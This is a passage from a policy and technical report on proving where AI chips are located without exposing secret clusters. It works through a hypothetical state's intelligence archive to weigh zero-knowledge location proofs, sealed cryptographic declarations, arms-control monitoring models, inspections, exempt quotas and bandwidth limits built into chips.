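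Only the reply for the archive's true position can contain the right answer. For any other point, the archive would have to send its reply before it had received all the parts of the challenge, so it sends filler. The verifiers can't read the replies or tell the real one from the filler. The archive finishes with a zero-knowledge proof that one of the replies is correct and belongs to a point in the allowed region.

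The work grows with the number of points. A country of 9 million square kilometers contains 90,000 squares 10 kilometers wide, and the archive would have to send a reply for each one at every check.

Girish and colleagues suggest using their method for export control, for example to prove that a GPU is in an American data center. But their result is theoretical and assumes perfectly synchronized clocks and instant computation. The full method needs quantum communication because ordinary signals cannot rule out several cheaters working together. A version without quantum communication is secure only against a single cheater.

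The method also hides the location only from verifiers who follow the protocol. Girish and colleagues have in mind a verifier like a phone company, which might study its logs but would not risk its customers noticing that it had broken the protocol. Varland's neighbor may be more willing to break it. The neighbor could aim a challenge only at the building it suspects and see whether anything replies. Girish and colleagues conjecture that a method using only broadcast signals could prevent this if the prover can recognize an aimed signal.

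Other zero-knowledge methods start from a location that a positioning system has already determined. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) present one in *Blockchain Based Zero-Knowledge Proof of Location in IoT* that lets users choose how much detail to reveal to a service. They report that the amount of computation does not depend on the inputs, and say the method suits services that can tolerate a delay. A monthly check on a chip can tolerate one, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

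### The residency-proof draft

The most detailed design for servers comes from a group that includes employees of JPMorgan Chase, Intel and Oracle. The group's *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a way for a server to prove that it is inside an approved boundary without disclosing its coordinates. In June the group replaced it with *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which kept the main steps. The design relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds the server's secret key.

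1. The organization that wants the proof issues a fresh random number for the server.
2. A satellite navigation receiver or a mobile network gives the server its coordinates.
3. The server produces a zero-knowledge proof that the coordinates are inside the approved boundary.
4. The TPM signs a bundle containing a digital fingerprint of the proof, the random number, the time and a fingerprint of the software that assembled the bundle.
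5. The verifier downloads the proof, checks that it matches the signed fingerprint, and reports whether the server is inside the boundary.

Neither the verifier nor anyone who relies on its report receives the coordinates. If a mobile network supplied them, however, the network's operator knows them too. The bundle also includes the TPM's public key and the time. Because the key is required, the verifier can recognize the same server each time it reports. Krishnan and colleagues nonetheless say that the design always protects the device's identity, because a fingerprint conceals details such as the receiver's serial number.

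In the June version, Krishnan and colleagues say that the location of a server in a known data center is typically not sensitive, and they recommend sending its raw coordinates to avoid the extra computing. That makes sense for the data centers that hold 34,000 of Varland's chips. The archive would need the zero-knowledge option, but under their design, whoever sets the verifier's policy decides which option is acceptable.

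The proof is also only as reliable as the coordinates, because the TPM signs whatever the receiver reports. Krishnan and colleagues therefore want evidence from independent sources, and their highest level of trust requires both authenticated satellite signals and confirmation from a mobile operator. To give the verifier more certainty, Varland would have to let a phone company know where the archive is, which conflicts with the aim of keeping its location secret.

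The TPM belongs to the server, so Varland would still have to prove which AI chips are attached to that server. Satellite signals often don't reach inside a data center. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that a few machines could establish the location for a whole cluster. This might need timing methods, which they leave to later documents. They also leave open who decides which country a boundary belongs to, which would matter for a chip in disputed territory.

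The proposal is a draft that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and it has not been adopted as a standard. It expires on December 15, 2026, unless a newer version replaces it. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026), a related draft labeled "if adopted", would give verifiers a common format for reporting a country, a subdivision or a city.

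### Sealed declarations

Varland may be willing to disclose the archive, but not before it knows whether its neighbor will keep its side of an agreement. A cryptographic commitment lets Varland fix the contents of a declaration now and reveal them later, in parts. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed this for North Korea's nuclear sites. The United States wanted a complete list, and North Korea had reason to fear that the Americans would use it to choose bombing targets if the talks failed. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had explored the idea for limits on the number of warheads.

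The commitment uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, typically 256 or 512 bits long. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from its fingerprint or find two texts with the same fingerprint.

Suppose a map of Varland has only four squares. Commercial data centers in squares 1 and 2 hold 20,000 and 14,000 chips, the archive in square 3 holds 16,000, and square 4 is empty. Varland writes a record for each square, including the empty one, and adds a long random number to each record. It then computes:

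- the fingerprints of the four records, H1, H2, H3 and H4
- H12, the fingerprint of H1 and H2 together
- H34, the fingerprint of H3 and H4 together
- the top fingerprint, which is that of H12 and H34 together

Varland gives its neighbor only the top fingerprint. To open square 1 a year later, it gives the neighbor that square's record and random number, along with H2 and H34. The neighbor recomputes H1, H12 and the top fingerprint. If the recomputed top fingerprint matches the one received at the start, Varland has not altered the record. The neighbor learns nothing about the archive, because H34 does not reveal what is in squares 3 and 4.

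The random numbers are necessary because a record contains so little information. Without them, if the neighbor obtained H3, it could compute the fingerprint of every plausible combination of square and chip count until one matched.

For North Korea, Philippe and colleagues use a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart. Their structure has 18 levels above the individual records, so opening one record requires only 18 other fingerprints of 256 bits each, or 576 bytes in total. An ordinary laptop could compute the whole structure. They also put some details in a second sealed layer, so that a state can disclose that a site exists before disclosing what is there.

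A seal shows that a declaration has not changed, but not that it was true or complete. Varland could have sealed a record that listed square 3 as empty. Philippe and colleagues let the other side name a suspicious location. The declaring state must then show whether its sealed list includes that location. If the location is listed, the parties plan a later inspection, and if it isn't, a special inspection follows. This gives the state a good reason to declare everything at the start.

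It also lets the neighbor confirm a guess with one question if the neighbor already suspects the archive. If the neighbor has no idea where to look, it could try one square after another, so an agreement would have to limit the number of these questions, as with any other repeated yes-or-no query.

Varland can give better evidence that it has declared all its chips than North Korea could for its warheads, because the seller knows how many chips Varland has. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the sealed counts add up to 50,000 without revealing any individual count. Once Varland opened the two commercial sites, its neighbor would know that 16,000 chips remained under seal, but not where they were or how many sites held them. The neighbor would at least have Varland's binding promise to account for them.

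A declaration goes out of date when chips move. Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state could make a new commitment at regular intervals and link each one to the last, so that it can't change earlier ones. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies a similar idea to individual warheads, giving each a "passport" made of linked commitments. Varland could keep such a passport for each chip.

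These seals all contain a state's claims, but the method by Girish and colleagues can also seal evidence. The archive would take part in a location check, keep the result encrypted, and open it only if a dispute arose about the day of the check. Unlike a written declaration, the result could be opened successfully only if the prover had been at the claimed location, under the same idealized assumptions as before.

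Sealed records may have to stay secret for decades. Philippe and colleagues point out that a future attack on the hash function could expose the contents or let a state substitute a false record. They recommend combining several hash functions, with each side choosing one it trusts, so that the seal remains secure as long as any one of the functions does.

### Addresses, sales records and deleted logs

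Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof has to travel over a network, and network messages carry the sender's address. Varland could send the finished proof through a government office in the capital, since a proof that arrives an hour late is still valid. The messages used to time the chip's distance are harder to reroute, because every detour makes the chip look farther away. Satellite navigation avoids this problem because a receiver only listens, so it sends no address for anyone to record.

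Cryptography also can't remove what the manufacturer already knows. If Nvidia recorded which key it put in each chip and who bought the chip, a key that appears in a residency proof may identify the buyer. Some signature methods prove that a chip is genuine without showing which chip it is, but if all the signatures look alike, one chip could answer 16,000 times. To count chips without identifying them, the scheme would have to limit each chip to one temporary name per round, so that repeated answers could be detected, and change that name every round, so that nobody could track the chip over time. The manufacturer would still have the shipping address whichever method Varland chose.

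Foreign-made hardware is a harder problem, because a chip that is supposed to send one bit might send more. Many digital signatures include a random number, and a dishonest manufacturer could make the chip encode its location in that number. Seventeen bits, like seventeen yes-or-no answers, could place a chip within an area the size of a small city, and a signature contains hundreds of bits. Varland could insist on signatures that involve no random choice, but a chip could still encode information in tiny differences in the timing of its replies.

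Publishing the design helps only if the finished chip matches it. Baker and colleagues list checking a scan of a chip's layout against the published design as another open problem. They count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into AI chips. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about back doors, and it is unlikely to accept an assurance that an American chip reveals only which country it is in.

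A landmark operator may offer to delete the delays after each check. Attestation could show that its server runs a program that deletes them, but not that nobody had copied the network traffic before it reached the program, or that no backup exists. A large cluster is hard to move, so one surviving log could be useful to a spy for years. Krishnan and colleagues describe an optional audit log that would keep a trace of every bundle so that a regulator could spot gaps. If the bundles contained only zero-knowledge proofs, Varland could let the regulator keep that log indefinitely, because it would never have contained the coordinates.

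## Military and disconnected clusters under an agreement between rival states

If Varland and its neighbor agreed to cap the computing power that either may use to train a single AI model, the neighbor would worry more about the archive's 16,000 chips than about Varland's commercial data centers, because a government training a forbidden model would probably do it at a secret site. The neighbor would therefore most want to count the chips in the clusters Varland most wants to hide.

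Many military and intelligence clusters are also air-gapped. If the intelligence agency cut the archive's cable, no outside landmark server could send its chips a challenge. A courier could still carry a challenge in on a disk and bring the signed replies out, which would prove that Varland has access to the chips but not where they are. If the round trip took an hour, the speed of light would only limit the chips' location to within 540 million kilometers, which would not rule out any place on Earth.

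A secret cluster may also have several uses. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. He points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. A monitor who only wanted to check the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the state can mobilize its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

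### Why more openness can prevent a deal

States often reject monitoring that would expose cheating because it can also make them easier to attack, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes more monitoring as the apparent solution to the fear of cheating. Neither side could gain from cheating if each could see everything the other was doing, so more monitoring should produce more agreements. But an inspector who confirms that a base has no banned weapons also learns something about how to attack it. A deal is possible only if some level of openness exposes cheating while keeping the inspected side safe.

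Their model has one state that could arm and another that could monitor it. With Varland as the first and its neighbor as the second, the main quantities are:

- *λ*, the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period
- *k*, what the project costs Varland
- *τ*, the chance that the neighbor detects a project that has not yet succeeded
- *G*, what success would gain Varland, compared with being punished
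- *S*, the most the neighbor can offer Varland for keeping the deal

Leaving out a small discount for waiting one period, Varland has no reason to cheat if:

*S* × [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] ≥ *λG* − *k*

The expression in brackets is the chance that cheating comes to light, which includes the chance that the project succeeds, because success would be obvious. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of success and costs 1 unit, while the deal is worth 20 to Varland. If success would gain Varland 50, the neighbor needs at least an 11 percent chance of detecting the project in each period to deter it. If success would gain Varland 100 instead, the neighbor needs at least a 39 percent chance. States that expect advanced AI to be decisive will therefore demand closer monitoring.

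This minimum is the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, because the neighbor must still prefer the deal to using what it has learned to attack or out-arm Varland. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing useful in a conflict, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In an online appendix, they also show that the main results hold when both sides can arm, as Varland and its neighbor can.

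The two requirements conflict more when the limited item is small or resembles civilian goods, because inspectors have to look more closely. They also conflict more when a state keeps other secrets in the same place. The archive has both problems, since its chips are the same model that commercial data centers use and the building is full of intercepted messages.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Much of their evidence comes from officials' statements about the risks of inspections, and officials may cite the risk of espionage when they have other reasons to refuse inspections. Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy only because fear of exposure keeps monitoring too weak to reassure them.

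Two of the model's assumptions fit location checks poorly. The first is that the neighbor never mistakes honest behavior for cheating. A timing check could raise a false alarm about the whole archive at once, and Coe and Vaynman say that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. The second is that a state can end its exposure by shutting the monitors out. Varland could expel inspectors in a day, but the neighbor would still know the archive's address, so Varland has more reason to be cautious than the model implies.

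### What a more precise location adds

Coe and Vaynman treat openness as a single scale on which detection and exposure rise together. Location resolution fits that scale less well when an agreement caps training, because more precise locations can greatly increase exposure while hardly improving detection.

Proof that all 50,000 chips are in Varland would show that none had gone to a secret site abroad. An attacker would learn only the total number of chips in the country, but the neighbor still could not tell whether the archive's chips were training a model or reading messages.

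Narrowing the location of the archive's chips to a 10-kilometer radius would reveal that 16,000 of them were close together. This is weak evidence of a forbidden training run, because the archive has that many chips and trains nothing, and a determined cheat could spread a run over many sites. But it would give an attacker a short list of buildings to check.

With an exact address, the neighbor could ask to send in inspectors or install monitoring devices, which might show what the chips were doing. Detection would improve sharply, but the site would no longer be secret. For a cap on training, the middle of the scale therefore looks like a poor choice for Varland. It would do better to offer either proof of country or real access to a few sites, and to refuse to give precise locations without any check on use. A cap on the number of chips at one site would be different, because the neighbor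 would need to know how the chips were grouped.

How much a state loses by disclosing a secret cluster also depends on how many it has. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says that combining monitoring with security is harder for relatively small nuclear forces. The same probably applies to computing. A great power with 40 secret clusters could reveal one and keep most of its capacity hidden. Varland's only secret cluster is the archive, so revealing it would leave no capacity hidden.

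### How earlier treaties dealt with secrets

Some arms agreements avoided inspections by limiting only weapons that spies could count. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers capped their large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to military production and only intrusive inspections could have reassured everyone. Britain objected to such inspections partly because they would have revealed its dangerously low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A state may likewise hide an AI cluster because the cluster is less powerful than rivals believe.

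Better spying can make an agreement possible without inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, American and Soviet talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks later produced the SALT I agreement because satellites had become good enough to monitor compliance. The missiles were in fixed silos that satellites could see. Satellites can also spot an AI data center of several hundred megawatts, but not the archive.

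Mobile missiles were harder to monitor because they could move at night and escape the satellites. In the early 1980s, the United States therefore proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Such inspections would have exposed Soviet missile designs as well as American stealth technology and radar, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal. The INF Treaty, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, relied on narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles made there.

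Soviet political leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections, concluding that the armed forces were resisting them mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman argues more generally in a 2026 book that domestic political change can make arms control possible, with either light monitoring or intensive verification.

Negotiators have also excluded military sites from monitoring. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this omission, arguing that inspecting the bases could have given the United States useful targeting information and that imperfect monitoring may be enough to support a deal.

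A state can cut off a rival's access before the treaty that grants it ends. In 2021, the United States and Russia agreed to a five-year extension of New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine in February 2022, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The extension expired in February 2026. A state that reveals a cluster under an agreement should therefore expect the cluster to still exist after the agreement ends.

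These precedents don't transfer easily to computers. The INF sensor had to recognize a banned object, but a cap on training bans an activity, and the same chip can process messages in the morning and train a model in the afternoon. A missile's destructive power also changes little from year to year, whereas better software lets the same chips train more capable models. One advantage of chips over missiles is that chips can sign statements about themselves. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds strong similarities between the two problems, including the need to protect sensitive information and to account for dual-use items across a whole country. But it predicts that states will accept less costly verification for AI as long as they consider AI a lower security priority than nuclear weapons.

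### Six ways to treat a secret cluster

Varland and its neighbor could handle the archive in at least six ways. The entries for full exemption, the quota and sealed landmarks are inferences from how such arrangements would work.

| Option | What the neighbor learns about the archive | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full exemption | The number of exempt chips, if it knows the total | Everything the chips do |
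| Exempt quota | Only that Varland exempts up to the agreed number | Everything the exempt chips do |
| Periodic on-site audits | Address, layout and number of chips | Violations between visits |
| Sampled chips sent to a neutral place | That Varland still has most of the chips | What they do and how they are grouped |
| Sealed landmark on site | How many chips are close together | What they do and where the site is |
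| No regulated AI chips at military facilities | Little, if the chips move elsewhere | Chips missing from the original count |

The 1963 test ban treaty set a precedent for full exemption by leaving out underground nuclear tests, because verifying a ban on them would have required intrusive inspections, but it still banned tests elsewhere. If Varland could exempt any chip by calling it military, it could move its whole training program to exempt sites, and the agreement would limit only the projects Varland was willing to have limited.

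#### Audits

Inspectors can audit an air-gapped building in person without a network connection, but the audit also reveals the building's address and layout. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving export-control inspectors a list of serial numbers, delivery records and a floor plan or rack map before they arrive.

Inspectors would be easier to fool on less intrusive visits. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment that accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment works, which requires more access to it.

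*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let sensitive facilities use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. But if the treaty's technical body judged the available checks insufficient, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors or approved devices confirm that they stayed off. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also considers stationing inspectors at some facilities permanently. Varland would find that hard to accept at the archive, because the inspectors could watch the staff come and go.

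The parties would also have to agree on how many visits are enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a broader test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley says that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. Suppose Varland and its neighbor were arguing over the same numbers, and inspectors came on random days and would recognize a violation if one was under way. Three visits a year would have a 42 percent chance of catching a violation that lasted two months, and seven would have a 72 percent chance. The two countries would still have to decide whether 42 percent is enough or whether four more visits are worth the added exposure.

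#### Chips sent out for inspection

Varland could bring chips to the inspectors instead. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar method for export controls, in which a verifier asks the owner to return particular chips at short notice. They rate the method as highly effective and relatively invasive. Under an agreement between rivals, Varland could deliver the chips to a neutral country, so no inspector would need to see the archive.

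A small sample can reveal a large diversion. If Varland had secretly sent 1,600 of the archive's 16,000 chips elsewhere and could not get them back in time, a request for 30 chips chosen at random would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 160 were missing, the chance would be 26 percent, and the neighbor would need to request about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance. The agency might also refuse to let hardware that had handled secret messages leave the building.

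#### A landmark inside the fence

A tamper-proof landmark server inside the archive could time the chips' replies over the building's internal network. A reply within 0.01 milliseconds, after subtracting the signing time, would show that a chip was within a kilometer of the server. The landmark could then sign a statement that 16,000 chips were within that distance, and a courier could carry it out. If Varland's own staff installed the landmark, the neighbor would learn how many chips were together but not where they were.

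This arrangement reverses the usual location check by revealing how the chips are grouped and hiding where they are. It is better suited to capping computing power than to enforcing export controls, because the neighbor couldn't tell from the statement which country the landmark was in. Limiting training would also require a device that checks what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues suggest network taps that both sides have vetted, which would compare the data passing between chips with the work the owner had declared.

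Varland would worry that the device contained a hidden transmitter, as Iraq had reason to worry about its inspectors' equipment. Daley proposes a standard he calls filterability. The device should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the device collected, kept and disclosed. Daley thinks no one has yet shown that monitoring of large AI clusters could meet this standard against a hostile state.

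#### Separate military and civilian sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because inspectors checking the chips might see other secrets. It describes such a ban as highly feasible within one to two years. It also suggests keeping AI chips in different buildings from other computers, so that measuring a site's power use, for example, would reveal only the AI work.

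*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a related obligation. States would have to keep their data center AI chips in factories, data centers, storage sites or destruction sites, except for limited time in transit, and report the chips' locations and identities to an international organization. If the neighbor could account for all of Varland's chips at other sites, it could check a ban on chips at military bases without entering the bases.

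Separating AI work from a military base protects the rest of the base better than it protects the AI work. The agency would have to send its intercepted messages to a declared data center that foreign inspectors could visit, and an enemy would have a new reason to attack that building. A ban limited to military facilities might also miss the archive, an intelligence site with a civilian cover. If Varland broadened the ban to include the archive, the agency would have to give up either its chips there or the site's civilian cover.

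### How large an exempt quota could be

A quota would let each state keep a fixed number of chips out of the checks. Its size should depend on the training run that the agreement forbids. Scher and Thiergart use 100,000 H100s as an example of the chips needed for a large run. Suppose the agreement bans any run that would keep that many busy for three months, which is 300,000 chip-months of work. If *Q* exempt chips could work together equally efficiently, they would complete the run in:

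300,000 / *Q* months

The archive's 16,000 chips would need about 19 months to finish the run. A quota of 5,000 chips would stretch it to five years, by which time other developers would probably have overtaken it. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make violations much harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. By that standard, the quota could be at most 1,000 chips.

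Improvements in software would erode any of these limits. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, exempt chips could train an equally capable model in the following times:

| Exempt chips | At signing | One year later | Two years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16,000 | 19 months | 6 months | 2 months |
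| 5,000 | 60 months | 20 months | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 300 months | 100 months | 33 months |

After two years, training the model would take only a ninth of the original computing power, so it would no longer exceed the cap even at a declared site. To keep preventing the training of models with the same ability, the parties would have to lower the cap and the quota together. A quota of 5,000 chips would shrink to about 560. The agency would object, but better software might also let it sort the same messages with fewer chips.

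The quota should also limit total computing power instead of the number of chips. Otherwise, Varland could replace 5,000 H100s with 5,000 chips that were four times as fast and shorten the run from five years to 15 months. Requiring Varland to scatter the exempt chips would slow the run less than one might expect. If splitting the run across sites added 30 percent to the work, 5,000 H100s would need 78 months instead of 60.

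Any chips that Varland had hidden from the original count would be available on top of the quota. With a quota of 5,000, a neighbor that thought it might have missed 2,000 chips would have to plan for 7,000 unchecked chips, which could finish the run in 43 months. Allies could also pool their quotas. Three states with 5,000 exempt chips each could finish in 20 months, or 26 with the 30 percent penalty.

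A quota can protect secrecy better than an open-ended exemption. If Varland withdrew all 5,000 chips on the first day and always left that number out of its reports, the neighbor could not tell how many of the exempt chips were in use, or when a secret site grew, because the gap in the reports would never change. Varland could exempt a military laboratory with 1,000 chips this way, but the archive is too large. A quota that covered all 16,000 of its chips would also be large enough for a forbidden training run.

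### Controlling chips without locating them

The neighbor might accept a larger quota if the exempt chips could not train large models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that strong controls built into chips could eventually remove the need to locate the chips. A chip might work only while it had a valid license from an international regulator, or run only models the regulator had approved.

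One possible control would limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires separate groups to keep sending each other corrections to the model, whereas using a finished model mostly requires sending text in and out. Scher and Thiergart estimate the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, using groups of 128 H100s:

| Traffic for each group | Data per second |
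| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training with methods that cut traffic by a factor of 10,000 | 13.1 megabytes |
| Using the finished model | 85 kilobytes |
| Suggested limit | 125 kilobytes |

The limit would let a group use the model normally but make even the more efficient kind of training about 100 times slower. The archive could keep using groups of 128 chips to read messages but could not combine all 16,000 for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart stress that the figures are illustrative. Better compression could let more training data through. Loading the Llama model under the limit would take about 75 days, so operators would need occasional periods of faster traffic.

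Their version uses special network equipment and relies on cameras and random inspections to detect tampering, so the verifier would still need to know where the archive was. To remove that need, designers would have to build the limit into the chips or seal it in a tamper-proof enclosure. Licensing could still work across an air gap, because a courier could bring each new license to the archive on a disk. The regulator would then know how many licenses Varland had requested, but not where the chips used them.

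Existing chips would also need the controls, and someone would have to find those chips first. Fitting a secure processor and an enclosure requires temporary physical access to each chip. Varland could bring the chips to a workshop in a neutral country and take them home afterward, which would keep the archive's address secret. Scher and Thiergart estimate that building the controls into new chips instead would take two to five years, including the time for those chips to replace most of the old ones.

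As with a device that measures its own location, both governments would have to trust the hardware. The secure processor does not have to be as fast as the AI chip, so designers could keep it simple enough for both sides to inspect. Even so, Scher and Thiergart say there is little precedent for a high-performance processor that rival states both trust.

Unlike a location check, licensing could cost Varland its intelligence system without an attack on the building, if the regulator refused to renew the archive's licenses during a crisis. The neighbor would gain a military advantage if it could influence that decision, so Coe and Vaynman's security requirement would still apply. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through a verification device. This would make it harder for the neighbor to shut down the archive alone, but if renewals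 also needed several approvals, the neighbor could block a renewal by withholding its approval. Varland could ask for licenses that last several years, but the neighbor would then have to wait longer to stop a violation.

Controls would not restrict chips that never had them. The neighbor could stop asking where Varland's licensed chips were, but it would still have to make sure that Varland had no hidden stock of older chips and no secret factory making new ones.
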